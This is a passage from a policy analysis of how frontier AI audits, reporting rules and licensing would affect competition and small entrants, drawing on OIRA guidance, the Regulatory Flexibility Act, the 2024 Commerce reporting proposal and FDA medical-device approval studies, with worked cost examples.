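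So the difference in treatment has to follow from expected costs or benefits. If an audit costs $2 million, and would prevent $50 million of expected harm at a frontier company but only $100,000 at a university lab, the agency should audit the company and exempt the lab. The company's wealth is irrelevant, so on this reasoning a 100-person startup whose model is as dangerous as OpenAI's would get no exemption, even if the audit hurt it far more. The audit would still prevent $50 million of expected harm for $2 million.

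If the audit makes the startup give up, the agency has to add the value of the lost competitor to the $2 million, but the Circular's passage on firm size gives no method for estimating that value. If the rule significantly affects many small entities, the agency must also do a separate analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act.

### The questions in OIRA's competition guidance

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs tried to fill some of this gap in October 2023 with guidance on competition. The guidance lists questions for agencies to ask while they are still designing a rule, when a small change might preserve competition with little loss of safety.

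An analysis under Circular A-4 begins with the market as it would be without the rule. To find out which products compete, an agency asks what customers would do if every producer of one product raised its price. If many businesses would switch from OpenAI's or Google's models to open-weight ones, then a rule that discouraged the release of weights would remove a competitor. If they would stay because they need the best model available, the rule would matter less to them.

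The guidance next considers the number of firms. It describes the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Four frontier companies with 25% each would score 4 × 25² = 2,500. The antitrust agencies' 2023 draft merger guidelines treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If one of the four left and the others split its customers equally, the score would rise to about 3,333. OIRA expects an exit to do more harm when there are few firms to start with, but it warns that concentration isn't conclusive. Four companies may compete hard if new ones can easily enter the market.

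Some companies may be unable or unwilling to get a licence. OIRA accepts that licences can improve safety and quality, and may even increase demand for the product. For example, a hospital might buy an AI model only because the government had approved it. OIRA asks agencies to weigh these gains against the effect of having fewer suppliers. It also asks them to consider separately anything that makes it more expensive to enter or leave a market, since a company may hesitate to enter a market that is expensive to leave. A rule that made AI developers monitor a model for ten years after withdrawing it would make leaving more expensive.

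Standards that treat firms differently can favour either small firms or established ones. An exemption for small firms gives them an advantage over large ones, and may reduce the rule's safety benefits. An exemption for existing firms, or for models already on sale, makes it harder for newcomers to compete. OIRA notes that even a fixed fine for each violation may favour large producers over small ones if the harm varies.

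Circular A-4's discussion of self-regulation weighs the expertise of an industry's own staff against the risk that existing firms will collude or write requirements that keep others out. The six companies that signed the White House accord would be in a good position to do either if Congress let them write the audit standard for everyone. Giving startups and academic researchers seats on the body that writes the standard would be an easy safeguard.

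Publishing information can reduce competition. When Denmark published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, prices appear to have risen because producers could see whether a rival was undercutting them. OIRA concludes that information helps competition most when customers can easily use it, and less when it is mainly useful to producers. A public report on how often a model gives dangerous answers would help customers choose between models without revealing prices. A report on planned training runs and release dates would be more useful to rivals, but the government could receive it confidentially.

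Regulation can also increase competition. The White House's *Investing in America to Create Fair and Competitive Markets* (2023), which announced the guidance, gave the example of common plug types for federally funded electric-car chargers. These let drivers choose a car without worrying about who owns the charging network. A safety test that every large customer accepted might similarly help an unknown AI startup, which could show every bank the same result instead of trying to satisfy each bank's own lawyers.

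OIRA does not consider every barrier to entry bad. Patients and doctors cannot easily tell whether a drug works, so licensing requirements for drug companies may make people better off even though they keep some companies out. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A business customer may also be unable to judge whether a model is safe, but most of the people a frontier model might kill are not its customers, so externality is a better reason for a barrier. OIRA also accepts that when a market has several serious problems, a rule that increases competition but leaves the other problems in place can reduce welfare. If a fifth developer lowered prices by 2% but skimped on security, customers might gain while everyone else became less safe.

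An agency often can't estimate any of this in dollars. OIRA tells it to describe important competition effects in words instead, using interviews, case studies and public comments. It also warns that incumbents can use their greater resources to present their side in great detail. An agency may therefore have to seek out small firms and potential entrants, and in AI the most important people to hear from may not have founded a company yet.

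### Whether anyone still has to follow it

OIRA described the guidance as recommendations that impose no requirements, so it was never binding. It has since lost its political support. OMB wrote it with members of the White House Competition Council, which President Biden created in his 2021 order on competition. President Trump revoked that order in August 2025 through Executive Order 14337. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that he also revoked Executive Order 14094, one of the orders on regulatory analysis that the guidance cites.

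Neither revocation withdrew the guidance by name, so its status is uncertain. OIRA wrote it to fit both the 2003 Circular and the planned revision, so the return of the 2003 text does not make it obsolete. Agencies probably may use its questions but will face no objection if they ignore them. The questions also have some support outside the Biden administration. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, welcomed them and predicted that agencies using them would propose better and probably fewer regulations.

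President Trump's Executive Order 14267, from April 2025, told agencies to find existing regulations that create monopolies, put up unnecessary barriers to entry or impose licensing requirements that unduly limit competition, so that the government could repeal or change them. The order doesn't set a test for new rules, but an agency that introduced an AI licence would be creating something much like what the order told it to look for, and would want a good explanation of why the barrier was necessary.

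Executive Order 14192, which restored the 2003 Circular, also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. Savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. A new AI agency would have no rules to repeal, so it would need help from another agency or an exemption. The order exempts rules on national security functions, and that exemption might cover a rule aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons.

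The offset requirement could make agencies less willing to estimate the cost of lost competition in dollars. Suppose a disclosure rule would cost $50 million a year in staff time, while a licence would cost $10 million in paperwork but also keep out a competitor. If the agency describes the lost competitor only in words, it has to find $50 million of savings for the disclosure rule and only $10 million for the licence, even if the licence costs the country far more.

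### From a price rise to a net loss

When an agency does try to estimate the loss, it usually starts with consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they actually pay. If the price rises from P₀ to P₁ and the quantity sold falls from Q₀ to Q₁, and demand is roughly a straight line between the two points, consumers lose:

½ × (P₁ − P₀) × (Q₀ + Q₁)

In a hypothetical market, Americans spend $100 billion a year on AI models. If a unit is whatever $1 bought at the original price, they buy 100 billion units. A rule drives out one developer, the others raise the price by 1% to $1.01, and customers buy 1% less, or 99 billion units. Customers lose ½ × $0.01 × (100 billion + 99 billion), or $995 million.

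Most of that money goes to the remaining developers. Customers pay them an extra cent on each of the 99 billion units they still buy, or $990 million in total. The Circular treats this as a transfer because it moves money from buyers to sellers without using anything up. The other $5 million is the loss to customers who stopped buying. They valued the billion units they no longer buy at between $1.00 and $1.01 each, so they lose an average of half a cent per unit.

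If the original price equalled the cost of supplying each unit, the developers lose nothing on the sales they no longer make. The country's net loss, which economists call the deadweight loss, is then $5 million. The official estimate of the rule's costs would therefore rise very little, even though the rule took almost a billion dollars from customers.

But suppose a unit costs only 67 cents to supply, so that 33% of the price was already margin. Each lost unit was worth at least $1.00 to a customer and would have used 67 cents of chips and electricity, so society loses between 33 and 34 cents on each of a billion units, or about $335 million in total. Developers still collect the extra $990 million, but they lose $330 million of margin on the units they no longer sell.

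The larger figure is probably more accurate for AI, because developers have to recover training costs through what they charge for queries. In the market that Goldstein and Salib sketched, the cost of answering queries was at most half of revenue. A 50% margin would raise the net loss to $505 million. A high margin increases society's loss from each lost sale, but it doesn't prove that developers are overcharging, since they also have to pay for training.

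The net loss also depends heavily on how much less customers buy. With the 33% margin, if they bought 2% less instead of 1%, the net loss would double to $670 million, while consumers' own loss would hardly change, at $990 million. An agency that has estimated only the price rise therefore knows roughly how much customers will lose, but very little about the cost to the country as a whole.

The money saved when a developer stays out of the market also reduces the loss, as in Schmalensee's model of entry. If the missing developer would have spent $200 million training a model that lasted one year, that money is now available for something else, and the net loss falls from $335 million to $135 million.

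Transfers still matter, even though they are left out of the net loss. Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order behind the Circular, lists distributive impacts and equity among what agencies should consider when they compare net benefits. An official could reasonably care that schools and hospitals were paying more so that OpenAI's shareholders could earn more. But she should state that concern openly rather than count the whole $995 million as a loss to society.

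The estimate also depends on whether the companies affected are American. Hay and Xie (2023) point out that under the 2003 Circular, agencies focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. If a rule drove DeepSeek out of the American market, the main estimate would include the harm to DeepSeek's American users but not DeepSeek's lost profits. The rule's estimated cost would also be higher if the company that gained from it were foreign, because a transfer from American customers to a foreign company counts as a cost to the United States.

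### Lost innovation

These figures all assume that the models on sale stay the same, so they leave out anything a new entrant would have invented, which may be the main reason to want another developer.

In the example with the 33% margin, supplying 100 billion units costs $67 billion a year. Suppose the missing developer had a one-in-twenty chance of finding a method that cut those costs by 10%, a year before anyone else found it. The method would save $6.7 billion, so a one-in-twenty chance of finding it is worth $335 million, as much as the entire loss from higher prices.

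Nobody knows whether one in twenty is the right number. DeepSeek is one success, and counting only the successes would exaggerate the chance. The rule could also increase innovation. OIRA acknowledges that limiting competition can sometimes do this, as patents are meant to, because a company may not invest in research if others will immediately copy the result. Adding a single figure for innovation to the cost of the rule would hide this uncertainty, so an agency could instead show a range of assumptions and calculate how large the effect would have to be to change its choice.

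### Counting the same cost twice

Compliance costs and price rises overlap. Suppose a rule makes developers monitor every query, which adds a cent to the cost of each unit, and they pass the whole cent on to customers. The price rises by 1%, as before, and consumers again lose $995 million. This time the developers spend the extra $990 million on monitoring instead of keeping it.

| Why the price rises by 1% | Consumers' loss | Change in developers' profit | Net loss |
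|---|---|---|---|
| A rival leaves; price began at cost | $995 million | +$990 million | $5 million |
| A rival leaves; margin began at 33% | $995 million | +$660 million | $335 million |
| Monitoring costs a cent per unit; margin began at 33% | $995 million | −$330 million | $1,325 million |

The net loss in the bottom row consists of $990 million of monitoring and $335 million from lost sales. Adding the $990 million monitoring cost to the consumers' $995 million loss, for a total of $1,985 million, would count the monitoring twice, because developers pay for it and then recover the cost from their customers.

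A fixed compliance cost, such as a $2 million safety report, raises the price only if it drives out a rival, as in Schmalensee's model. If it does, the agency should count the $2 million for each developer that files a report and add the net loss from having one fewer competitor.

Investment figures can lead to the same mistake. If a rule lowers a startup's valuation by $40 million because investors expect lower profits, the lower valuation and the lower profits are the same loss. A fall in venture funding is not a separate loss either, since investors still have the money and can put it into something else. The cost to society is the value of what the startup would have produced minus the value of what the money produces instead.

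## What the Regulatory Flexibility Act analysis sees and misses

Under Circular A-4, an agency adds up a rule's effects on the whole country. The Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA) of 1980 makes it look separately at small entities, meaning small businesses, non-profits and local governments. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for AI developers in 2024, it dealt with the RFA in about a page, although an RFA analysis seems the natural place to find out whether an AI rule would keep startups out. The discussion was short because the department decided that none of the developers above the rule's thresholds was small.

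### From proposal to court

The RFA applies only when an agency must publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it final. *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 195 of the 283 significant final rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 met this condition. Agencies skipped the proposal for the other 88, as the law allows in emergencies and some other cases.

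Export controls can be issued without a Regulatory Flexibility Act analysis. In January 2025 Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that it also put the first controls on exporting the weights of models above a compute threshold. Because Commerce made it an interim final rule, without a proposal, the Act did not require a small-entity analysis. The Trump administration later said it would repeal the rule, but another administration could require licenses to export frontier weights in the same way.

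When the RFA does apply, the agency publishes an initial analysis with the proposed rule. The agency estimates how many small entities must comply and describes what they must do and what professional skills they will need. It also describes significant alternatives that would cost small entities less and still achieve the rule's purpose, such as later deadlines, simpler reports or exemptions. The agency publishes a final analysis with the final rule, in which it answers comments, describes what it did to reduce the burden, and explains why it rejected the other options. It doesn't have to choose the cheapest option for small entities.

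Section 605(b) lets an agency skip this analysis if its head certifies that the rule will not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, and gives a factual basis. The Act defines neither "significant" nor "substantial". In its guide for agencies, the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration (SBA), suggests that a cost could be significant if it exceeds 1% of revenue or 10% of profits, and that a number could be substantial if it is 25% of the small entities in the sector. Agencies may use other thresholds.

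The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have an extra duty. Before proposing a rule they cannot certify, these three agencies must convene a panel with officials from Advocacy and OIRA, hear from small entities, and publish the panel's recommendations. The duty does not apply to Commerce, and it would not apply to a new AI agency unless Congress extended it. A small AI developer would therefore have no right to be heard before the agency had settled on a draft.

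Since 1996, a small entity harmed by a final rule has been able to challenge the certification or the final analysis in court, usually within a year. It cannot sue over the initial analysis alone. Judges mostly check that the agency made a reasonable effort to follow the procedure. They can send the rule back to the agency and suspend enforcement against small entities. In 1998, a federal judge in Florida found that the Commerce Department had wrongly certified new quotas on shark fishing, and he ordered it to redo its analysis but left the quotas in force. A startup that won a similar case against an AI rule might have to keep obeying the rule while the agency redid its analysis.

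### How well agencies comply

Of the 195 rules subject to the RFA in GAO's study, agencies certified 142 (73%) at the proposal stage and wrote initial analyses for the other 53. GAO looked closely at four agencies, including EPA and SBA itself, and concluded that they generally did what the statute requires.

The reasoning was weaker. GAO examined 37 certifications in which the agency found some effect on small entities. In 27, the agency didn't say how many small entities would count as a substantial number, and in 13 it gave no threshold for a significant impact. A company that disagrees with a certification missing either threshold can't tell what it would have to disprove.

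Many agencies have had no recent training in the RFA, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that wrote the 2024 AI proposal. BIS was among the ten agencies that issued the most significant rules in 2022 and 2023, but it received no RFA training from Advocacy between 2019 and 2023. In April 2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations for improvement as open.

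Advocacy thinks GAO was far too lenient. Its angry reply, SBA Office of Advocacy's *Statement of Actions Taken in Response to GAO Report Number GAO-25-106950* (2025), covers 419 major final rules issued under President Biden. Agencies considered the effects on small entities in only 35% of them, certified another 49%, and claimed an exemption for most of the rest. Advocacy sees a contradiction in calling a rule major for the economy but insignificant for small businesses, because small businesses account for almost half of the economy.

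The contradiction is weaker than it looks, at least for AI, because a rule could cost OpenAI, Google and Anthropic $100 million a year without applying to any small business. Advocacy itself concedes that the two tests are different. But GAO mostly checked whether agencies had included the right elements, not whether their conclusions were correct. Neither study measures how many certifications were wrong.

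Advocacy is more convincing about the consequences of a wrong certification. The agency no longer has to convene a panel, where one would have been required, or publish a plain-language guide that explains to small entities how to comply. For a 20-person AI company without a lawyer, the guide might be more useful than the economic analysis.

### The Commerce proposal of September 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of powerful models. The resulting proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, acquired a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months.

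These developers would have notified BIS every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions about their training plans, their cybersecurity, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers would have had 30 days to answer, 14 to correct an incomplete answer, and seven to reply to follow-up questions. A developer that reported once and then had nothing more to report would still have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

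Commerce certified the proposal under section 605(b). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". It reasoned that small entities do not typically have access to the computing power involved. Commerce estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined.

If 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time. At $150 an hour, that would cost $50,000. The true cost might have been higher, because the deadlines would be harder for a company with one security engineer to meet than for Google, and BIS could have added further questions. Even ten times the $50,000 estimate would be a small expense for a company that could afford a training run of this size.

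The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025, but Commerce did not drop the proposal immediately. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows it at the "Final Rule Stage" in the spring 2025 agenda, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not include it among the withdrawn rules in its summary of the department's agenda. The listing may just be left over from the previous administration. Commerce based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so a future president could revive it.

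### Would an AI startup count as small?

The RFA uses the Small Business Administration's definition of a small business, which sets a limit for each industry on either annual revenue or number of employees. The test doesn't depend on how much money a company has raised, but Commerce treated "well-resourced" and "small" as opposites.

A company can be small by this definition and still train a model above the threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a real training run, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost around $140 million. A startup that had raised $500 million could pay for three such runs before it had many customers.

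Two hypothetical startups each have 150 employees and $10 million a year in sales. One has just raised $500 million and the other $2 billion, about as much as Thinking Machines Lab raised in its first round. SBA does not count investors' money as revenue, but it does count the interest earned on it. At 4%, the first startup earns $20 million in interest in its first year and the second earns $80 million, which brings their revenue to $30 million and $90 million. The table applies the limits from SBA's March 2023 list, which Commerce used.

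| Main industry | SBA limit | Startup with $500 million | Startup with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure and data processing | $40 million in revenue | Small | Not small |
| Software publishing | $47 million in revenue | Small | Not small |
| Scientific and engineering research | 1,000 employees | Small | Small |

Commerce thought the computing infrastructure category fit best. A company that hasn't started selling its model could argue that it is a research business, in which case even the $2 billion startup would be small. SBA averages revenue over up to five years, so the richer startup could also become small as it spent its money and earned less interest. SBA adjusts the dollar limits from time to time, but the result for a research business doesn't depend on them.

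The affiliation rules can change whether a company counts as small. SBA adds together the revenue and employees of companies when one controls the other or the same investor controls both. Owning at least half the shares counts as control, and so does a minority stake that lets its holder block ordinary business decisions. If a venture fund can veto the startup's annual budget and also controls another company with 900 employees, SBA could count all 1,050 employees, which would put the startup over the research limit. A passive 5% stake held by Nvidia normally wouldn't affect the count. xAI can't count as small, however few people work there, because SpaceX owns it.

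So Commerce's conclusion was probably right, even though its reasoning was wrong. A reporting cost of $50,000 is 0.5% of $10 million in sales, which is below the 1% that Advocacy suggests. The result would be less clear for a startup with $2 million in total revenue, because the same cost would be 2.5% of that.

Whether one or two such startups are a "substantial number" depends on the comparison group. They are a tiny share of all small companies in computing infrastructure, but they could be every small company that trains models above 10²⁶ operations. A department that wants to certify a frontier AI rule can therefore usually choose a group large enough to allow it.

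An agency could do better by writing its own definition of a small business, which the RFA allows after the agency consults Advocacy and takes public comments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own size standards for the companies it licenses. An AI regulator could base its definition on annual spending on computing power. That would classify the $2 billion startup as large, as Commerce assumed it was, but would still protect a company with 150 employees and very little money.

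### Universities and non-profit labs

The duty to report covered any organisation formed under American law. The proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres, but Commerce did not mention universities when it certified the rule.

The RFA counts a non-profit as small if it is independently owned and operated and not dominant in its field, regardless of its revenue or staff. Stanford could qualify despite an endowment of tens of billions of dollars. The University of Washington could not, because it belongs to a state, and the only governments the RFA counts as small are local ones with fewer than 50,000 people. Researchers from both universities built the s1 model, so a rule that stopped their project would have affected one small entity and one large one.

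The word "field" is open to interpretation. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is far from dominant in AI research as a whole, but it looks much closer to dominant if the field is American non-profits that publish both language models and their training data.

Even if a university counts as small, the analysis may miss the harm to its researchers, because agencies usually compare the cost of a rule with the revenue of the whole university, not the lab. A $2 million compliance cost would far exceed the budget of a small fine-tuning project. But it is only about 0.02% of revenue for a university that takes in $9 billion a year, so an agency could call the impact insignificant even if the rule ended the project.

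Few academic labs were likely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The executive order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size costs about $140,000, which many research groups can afford. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 with around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, some twenty times the threshold. Commerce left these models to a separate survey, so the proposal it certified did not include the part of the policy most likely to affect academic scientists.

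### Customers, and companies that don't exist yet

The RFA requires an agency to consider a rule's effects only on small entities that are themselves subject to the rule. The federal appeals court in Washington held this in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1985), a case about a rule that let electric utilities charge customers for part of the cost of power plants still under construction. Small cooperatives that bought electricity from those utilities expected to pay more, but the rule regulated the utilities, so the agency didn't have to analyze its effect on the cooperatives.

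The same court followed this reading in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. EPA* (2001). EPA had limited emissions from plants that burn hazardous waste, and businesses that produced the waste faced higher disposal costs. EPA did not have to analyse the effect on those businesses, because the limits applied to the plants.

A practical argument for the doctrine is that a rule on electricity or AI models slightly affects almost every business in the country, and an agency that had to trace every effect might never finish. But the doctrine also leaves most of the small companies with a stake in frontier AI out of the analysis. If a testing rule applied only to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a ten-person company that built its product on their models would not count, even if the rule caused a six-month delay in a model it needed.

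The doctrine is especially awkward for open-weight models, because whether a harm appears in the analysis can depend on whom the agency chooses to regulate. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent people from removing a model's safety training. It could forbid a large company from releasing the weights, or it could require everyone who modifies the weights to get approval. Both rules might end the same university research. But only the large company is subject to the first rule, so the agency can certify that no small entity is affected. The second rule applies to thousands of small developers and non-profits, and the agency would probably have to write a full analysis.

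Agencies may study indirect effects voluntarily, and Advocacy encourages it, but they rarely do. GAO found no discussion of them in 30 of the 37 certifications or in any of the 20 full analyses it reviewed. H.R. 421, a bill in Congress, would require agencies to include reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, whether or not the rule regulates the small entity directly. This would overturn the result in both court cases. Business groups also support the Prove It Act, another bill to strengthen the RFA. In its February *Joint Trades Letter RFA 2026* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking the House to pass it. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

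Even if agencies counted indirect effects, the analysis would still miss companies that never enter. The initial analysis estimates how many small entities the rule will apply to, and agencies usually base that estimate on lists of existing firms. Suppose a licence would cost $50 million and deter five developers that would otherwise start up over the next three years. If the only developers today are large, the agency finds no small entities and certifies the rule. Because the five companies don't exist, they have no revenue to compare with the cost and can't sue.

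The RFA does not prevent an agency from forecasting entry. Commerce said that the number of developers above its thresholds would grow as AI advanced, but suggested that this growth might be limited because the Secretary would update the thresholds. It did not estimate how many there would be. Even a three-year forecast would have forced it to consider whether some of the new developers would be startups.

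The RFA requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect a substantial number of small entities. That is far too slow for AI, given that OpenAI was only a year old ten years ago.

### What the analysis adds to a competition assessment

Congress passed the RFA partly because it believed that treating large and small organisations alike had harmed competition and discouraged innovation. But the analysis the Act requires measures the burden on small entities, which can differ greatly from the effect on competition.

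An agency would have to write a full analysis of a rule that cost 5,000 small software companies 2% of their revenue each, even if every company survived and prices hardly changed. A rule that kept out the one startup capable of challenging OpenAI would probably do far more damage to competition, but the agency could certify it and skip the full analysis, because one company is rarely a "substantial number" of small entities.

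The RFA analysis also leaves out competitors that are too big to be small entities but much weaker than the leaders. If a rule drove xAI out of the market, the analysis would not count the loss, because xAI is not a small entity. Under Circular A-4, an agency still has to estimate market shares, price rises and the resulting losses to customers.

The RFA adds a duty to look for a lighter version of the rule and explain in public why the agency did or didn't adopt it. Circular A-4 also asks agencies to consider alternatives, but a small company can't take an agency to court for ignoring it. The duty has limits in practice. GAO found that 16 of 20 initial analyses described alternatives, and 13 of 20 final ones described steps to reduce the burden on small entities.

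Looking for effects on small entities sometimes changes a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed making more airports adopt formal safety management systems. It certified that the proposal would not have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, but asked for comments about the cost to small airports. Many commenters described burdens on them. The agency then wrote a final analysis and changed the rule to cover fewer small airports.

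Commerce could have done something similar with its AI proposal. It asked for comments on how often developers should report, but not on whether small ones needed different terms. A full analysis would have had to consider options such as annual reports for a company with one model, 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions, or dropping the seven quarterly confirmations. None of these would have made much difference to a startup spending $140 million on training. If the rule had instead required BIS to approve each model before release, the same procedure would have led Commerce to consider a shorter review for small developers, and the time saved could have been worth millions of dollars to each.

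## What licensing would cost entrants

Most companies can sell a product without government approval, but a company that needs a licence has to wait for it. For a startup, that wait usually comes before it has earned any revenue. This can make licensing the most expensive of the four options for an entrant, but the cost depends on what the government licenses and at what point.

### Licensing the developer, the training run or the release

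An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), considered licences for developing a frontier model and for deploying it widely. It noted that either licence could apply to the company or to the activity.

Licensing the developer would work roughly like licensing a bank. Before training anything, the startup files a description of how it will protect its models from theft, who is responsible for risk, and how it will record safety incidents. Officials read the file, perhaps inspect the premises, and then grant the licence or list what is missing. Most of the cost comes before filing, because the startup has to hire security staff while it has no model to protect. The regulator has discretion over how much security is enough, which affects the cost because protection against a criminal gang is much cheaper than protection against a foreign intelligence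 service. The delay happens only once, though, and a developer that gets the licence can spread the cost over all its later models.

If the government licenses each training run, a startup has to file a plan covering the computing power, the data and the expected risks. American regulators similarly require a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. The main cost of waiting is idle chips. A startup that has rented a cluster for $10 million a month loses $30 million during a three-month review, whereas Google can use its chips to answer customers' queries. Officials also have to guess what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. They need a policy on changes too, since developers often restart a run or alter the data halfway through, and each change could require a new application.

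A release licence resembles drug approval. The developer trains the model, tests it and files the results. The regulator studies them, asks for more tests and decides whether to allow the release, possibly with conditions such as monitoring users. Each request for more tests lengthens the wait. This design gives officials the most discretion, because they have to decide how much danger is acceptable and how much evidence is enough.

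A licensing decision that comes after training can deter an entrant that would have gone ahead if the decision came first. The startup in the earlier example, which spends $200 million on training and $2 million on compliance to earn $240 million, needs at least an 84% chance of getting a release licence to break even, so it won't start if its chance is 80%. If the same decision comes before training, a refusal costs it only the $2 million. It then goes ahead, because its expected profit is 0.8 × $40 million − $2 million, or $30 million.

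An early decision is cheaper for the startup, but the public learns less from it about safety, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training. A regulator could reduce this conflict by publishing the tests and pass marks in advance, so that the startup could judge its chances before spending the $200 million.

### What a 90-day review costs

This example assumes that approval is certain and only the wait matters. As before, the startup spends $5 million a month on staff and chips, and its investors want a 15% annual return.

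| Length of review | Loss from earning revenue later | Staff and chips during the wait | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | $0 | $0 | $38 million |
| 90 days | $8 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 180 days | $16 million | $30 million | −$8 million |

The 90-day wait costs $23 million, more than eleven times as much as the paperwork, but the project is still worthwhile unless the review lasts about five months. A legal limit of 90 days therefore gives little protection if officials can pause the count whenever they ask a question. The table slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because the staff could spend the time working on the next model. But the startup would still have to raise the money to pay them from investors who don't yet know whether it will be allowed to sell anything.

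These figures exclude competition from newer models, which can make the loss much larger. The average stretch in the technical lead has recently lasted at most six to nine months, and the median was probably shorter, since a few long stretches can raise an average. Ninety days is a third to a half of that six-to-nine-month period.

A model doesn't necessarily lose that share of its time ahead of rivals, however. Suppose a startup finishes the best model at its price on January 1, and an incumbent finishes a better one on July 1. If both wait 90 days, the startup still has six months on the market before the better model arrives. If the incumbent's review takes only 30 days, because officials already know its systems, the startup has four months. If the incumbent doesn't have to wait at all, the startup has three. An equal delay therefore hurts the startup mainly by using up its cash, while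 a shorter delay for the incumbent also reduces the startup's time in the lead.

### Models already on sale

Congress would probably exempt models already in use from a new licensing law, which lawyers call grandfathering. Withdrawing those models until the regulator had reviewed each one would immediately cut off the hospitals, banks and programmers that use them.

Suppose customers spend $40 million a month on models of a certain quality, and an incumbent already sells one when the law takes effect. A week later, a startup finishes a model that is just as good and just as safe, and would have won half the sales. While the startup waits through a 90-day licensing review, the incumbent takes in $120 million instead of $60 million. The delay doesn't make the public much safer, because an equally dangerous model is already on sale.

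The advantage lasts longer if the exemption covers updates. An incumbent could keep training its exempt model until it was in effect selling a new model under an old name. Companies with a nearly finished model would also have a reason to rush its release before the deadline, perhaps with less testing than they had planned.

Exemptions of this kind can be hard to end. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over medical devices in 1976. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) notes that many types of high-risk device that predate the law never officially had to go through the FDA's full approval process.

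An expiry date for the exemption would help. Existing models could stay on sale for a year, for example, while their owners applied for licences. The government could also extend the exemption to any new model that is no more capable than one already on sale. Makers of moderate-risk medical devices have a comparable route at the FDA, in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms in which even this route took ten months and cost $24 million on average, compared with $75 million for full approval of a high-risk device. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, also considered the route insufficient to ensure safety. Equivalence would be harder to judge for AI than for devices, since a model that is worse at most tasks could be better at designing viruses.

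### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on who waits longest for approval. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first high-risk device of each kind, such as the first coronary stent, with later ones. The working paper covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

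Pioneer devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Stern put the cost of the extra delay at $6.7 million, while the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market was $94 million. These are rough calculations. In a 2014 version of the paper, Stern instead expressed the loss as about 8% of a product's expected lifetime revenue.

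Small firms, meaning privately held companies with revenue under $500 million, made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the pioneering ones. The slow review may have discouraged them, but they may also have lacked the money for pioneering research, which would be expensive even without a regulator. The sample includes only approved devices, so it leaves out any that companies abandoned before approval.

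Approval times seem to have depended a good deal on whether it was clear what evidence the FDA wanted, and little on how new the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, later approvals took about 40% less time, a saving of 6.1 months.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would usually be the first to apply for a licence with a new level of AI capability, so they would face most of the pioneer's delay, and a startup six months behind would benefit from what the regulator had learned. But an entrant would face the same delay if it were the first open-weight developer to apply, or the first company with a new way of training, even if its model were less capable than GPT-4.

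Stern shows that pioneers wait longer, and Rogers studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some types of device, comparing them with similar types whose rules stayed the same. When the FDA moved a type from its strictest category to the middle one, entry by entirely new firms rose by 600%. Entry by firms that already made other devices rose fivefold, so incumbents benefited too. Innovation increased most among smaller firms with less experience of regulation, and serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise by a statistically significant amount. When the FDA moved lower-risk devices from the middle category to the lightest, new entry rose by 72%, the price of outpatient procedures using them fell by 32%, and serious incidents became rarer.

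Those numbers come from established products such as soft contact lenses, which weakens them as an argument against licensing frontier models. Rogers argues that testing before sale is more valuable while nobody yet knows how a product fails, and frontier models are much closer to that stage. The study therefore better supports dropping the licence once people have used models of a given capability for several years than never requiring one.

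### Licensing weights in the 2025 export rule

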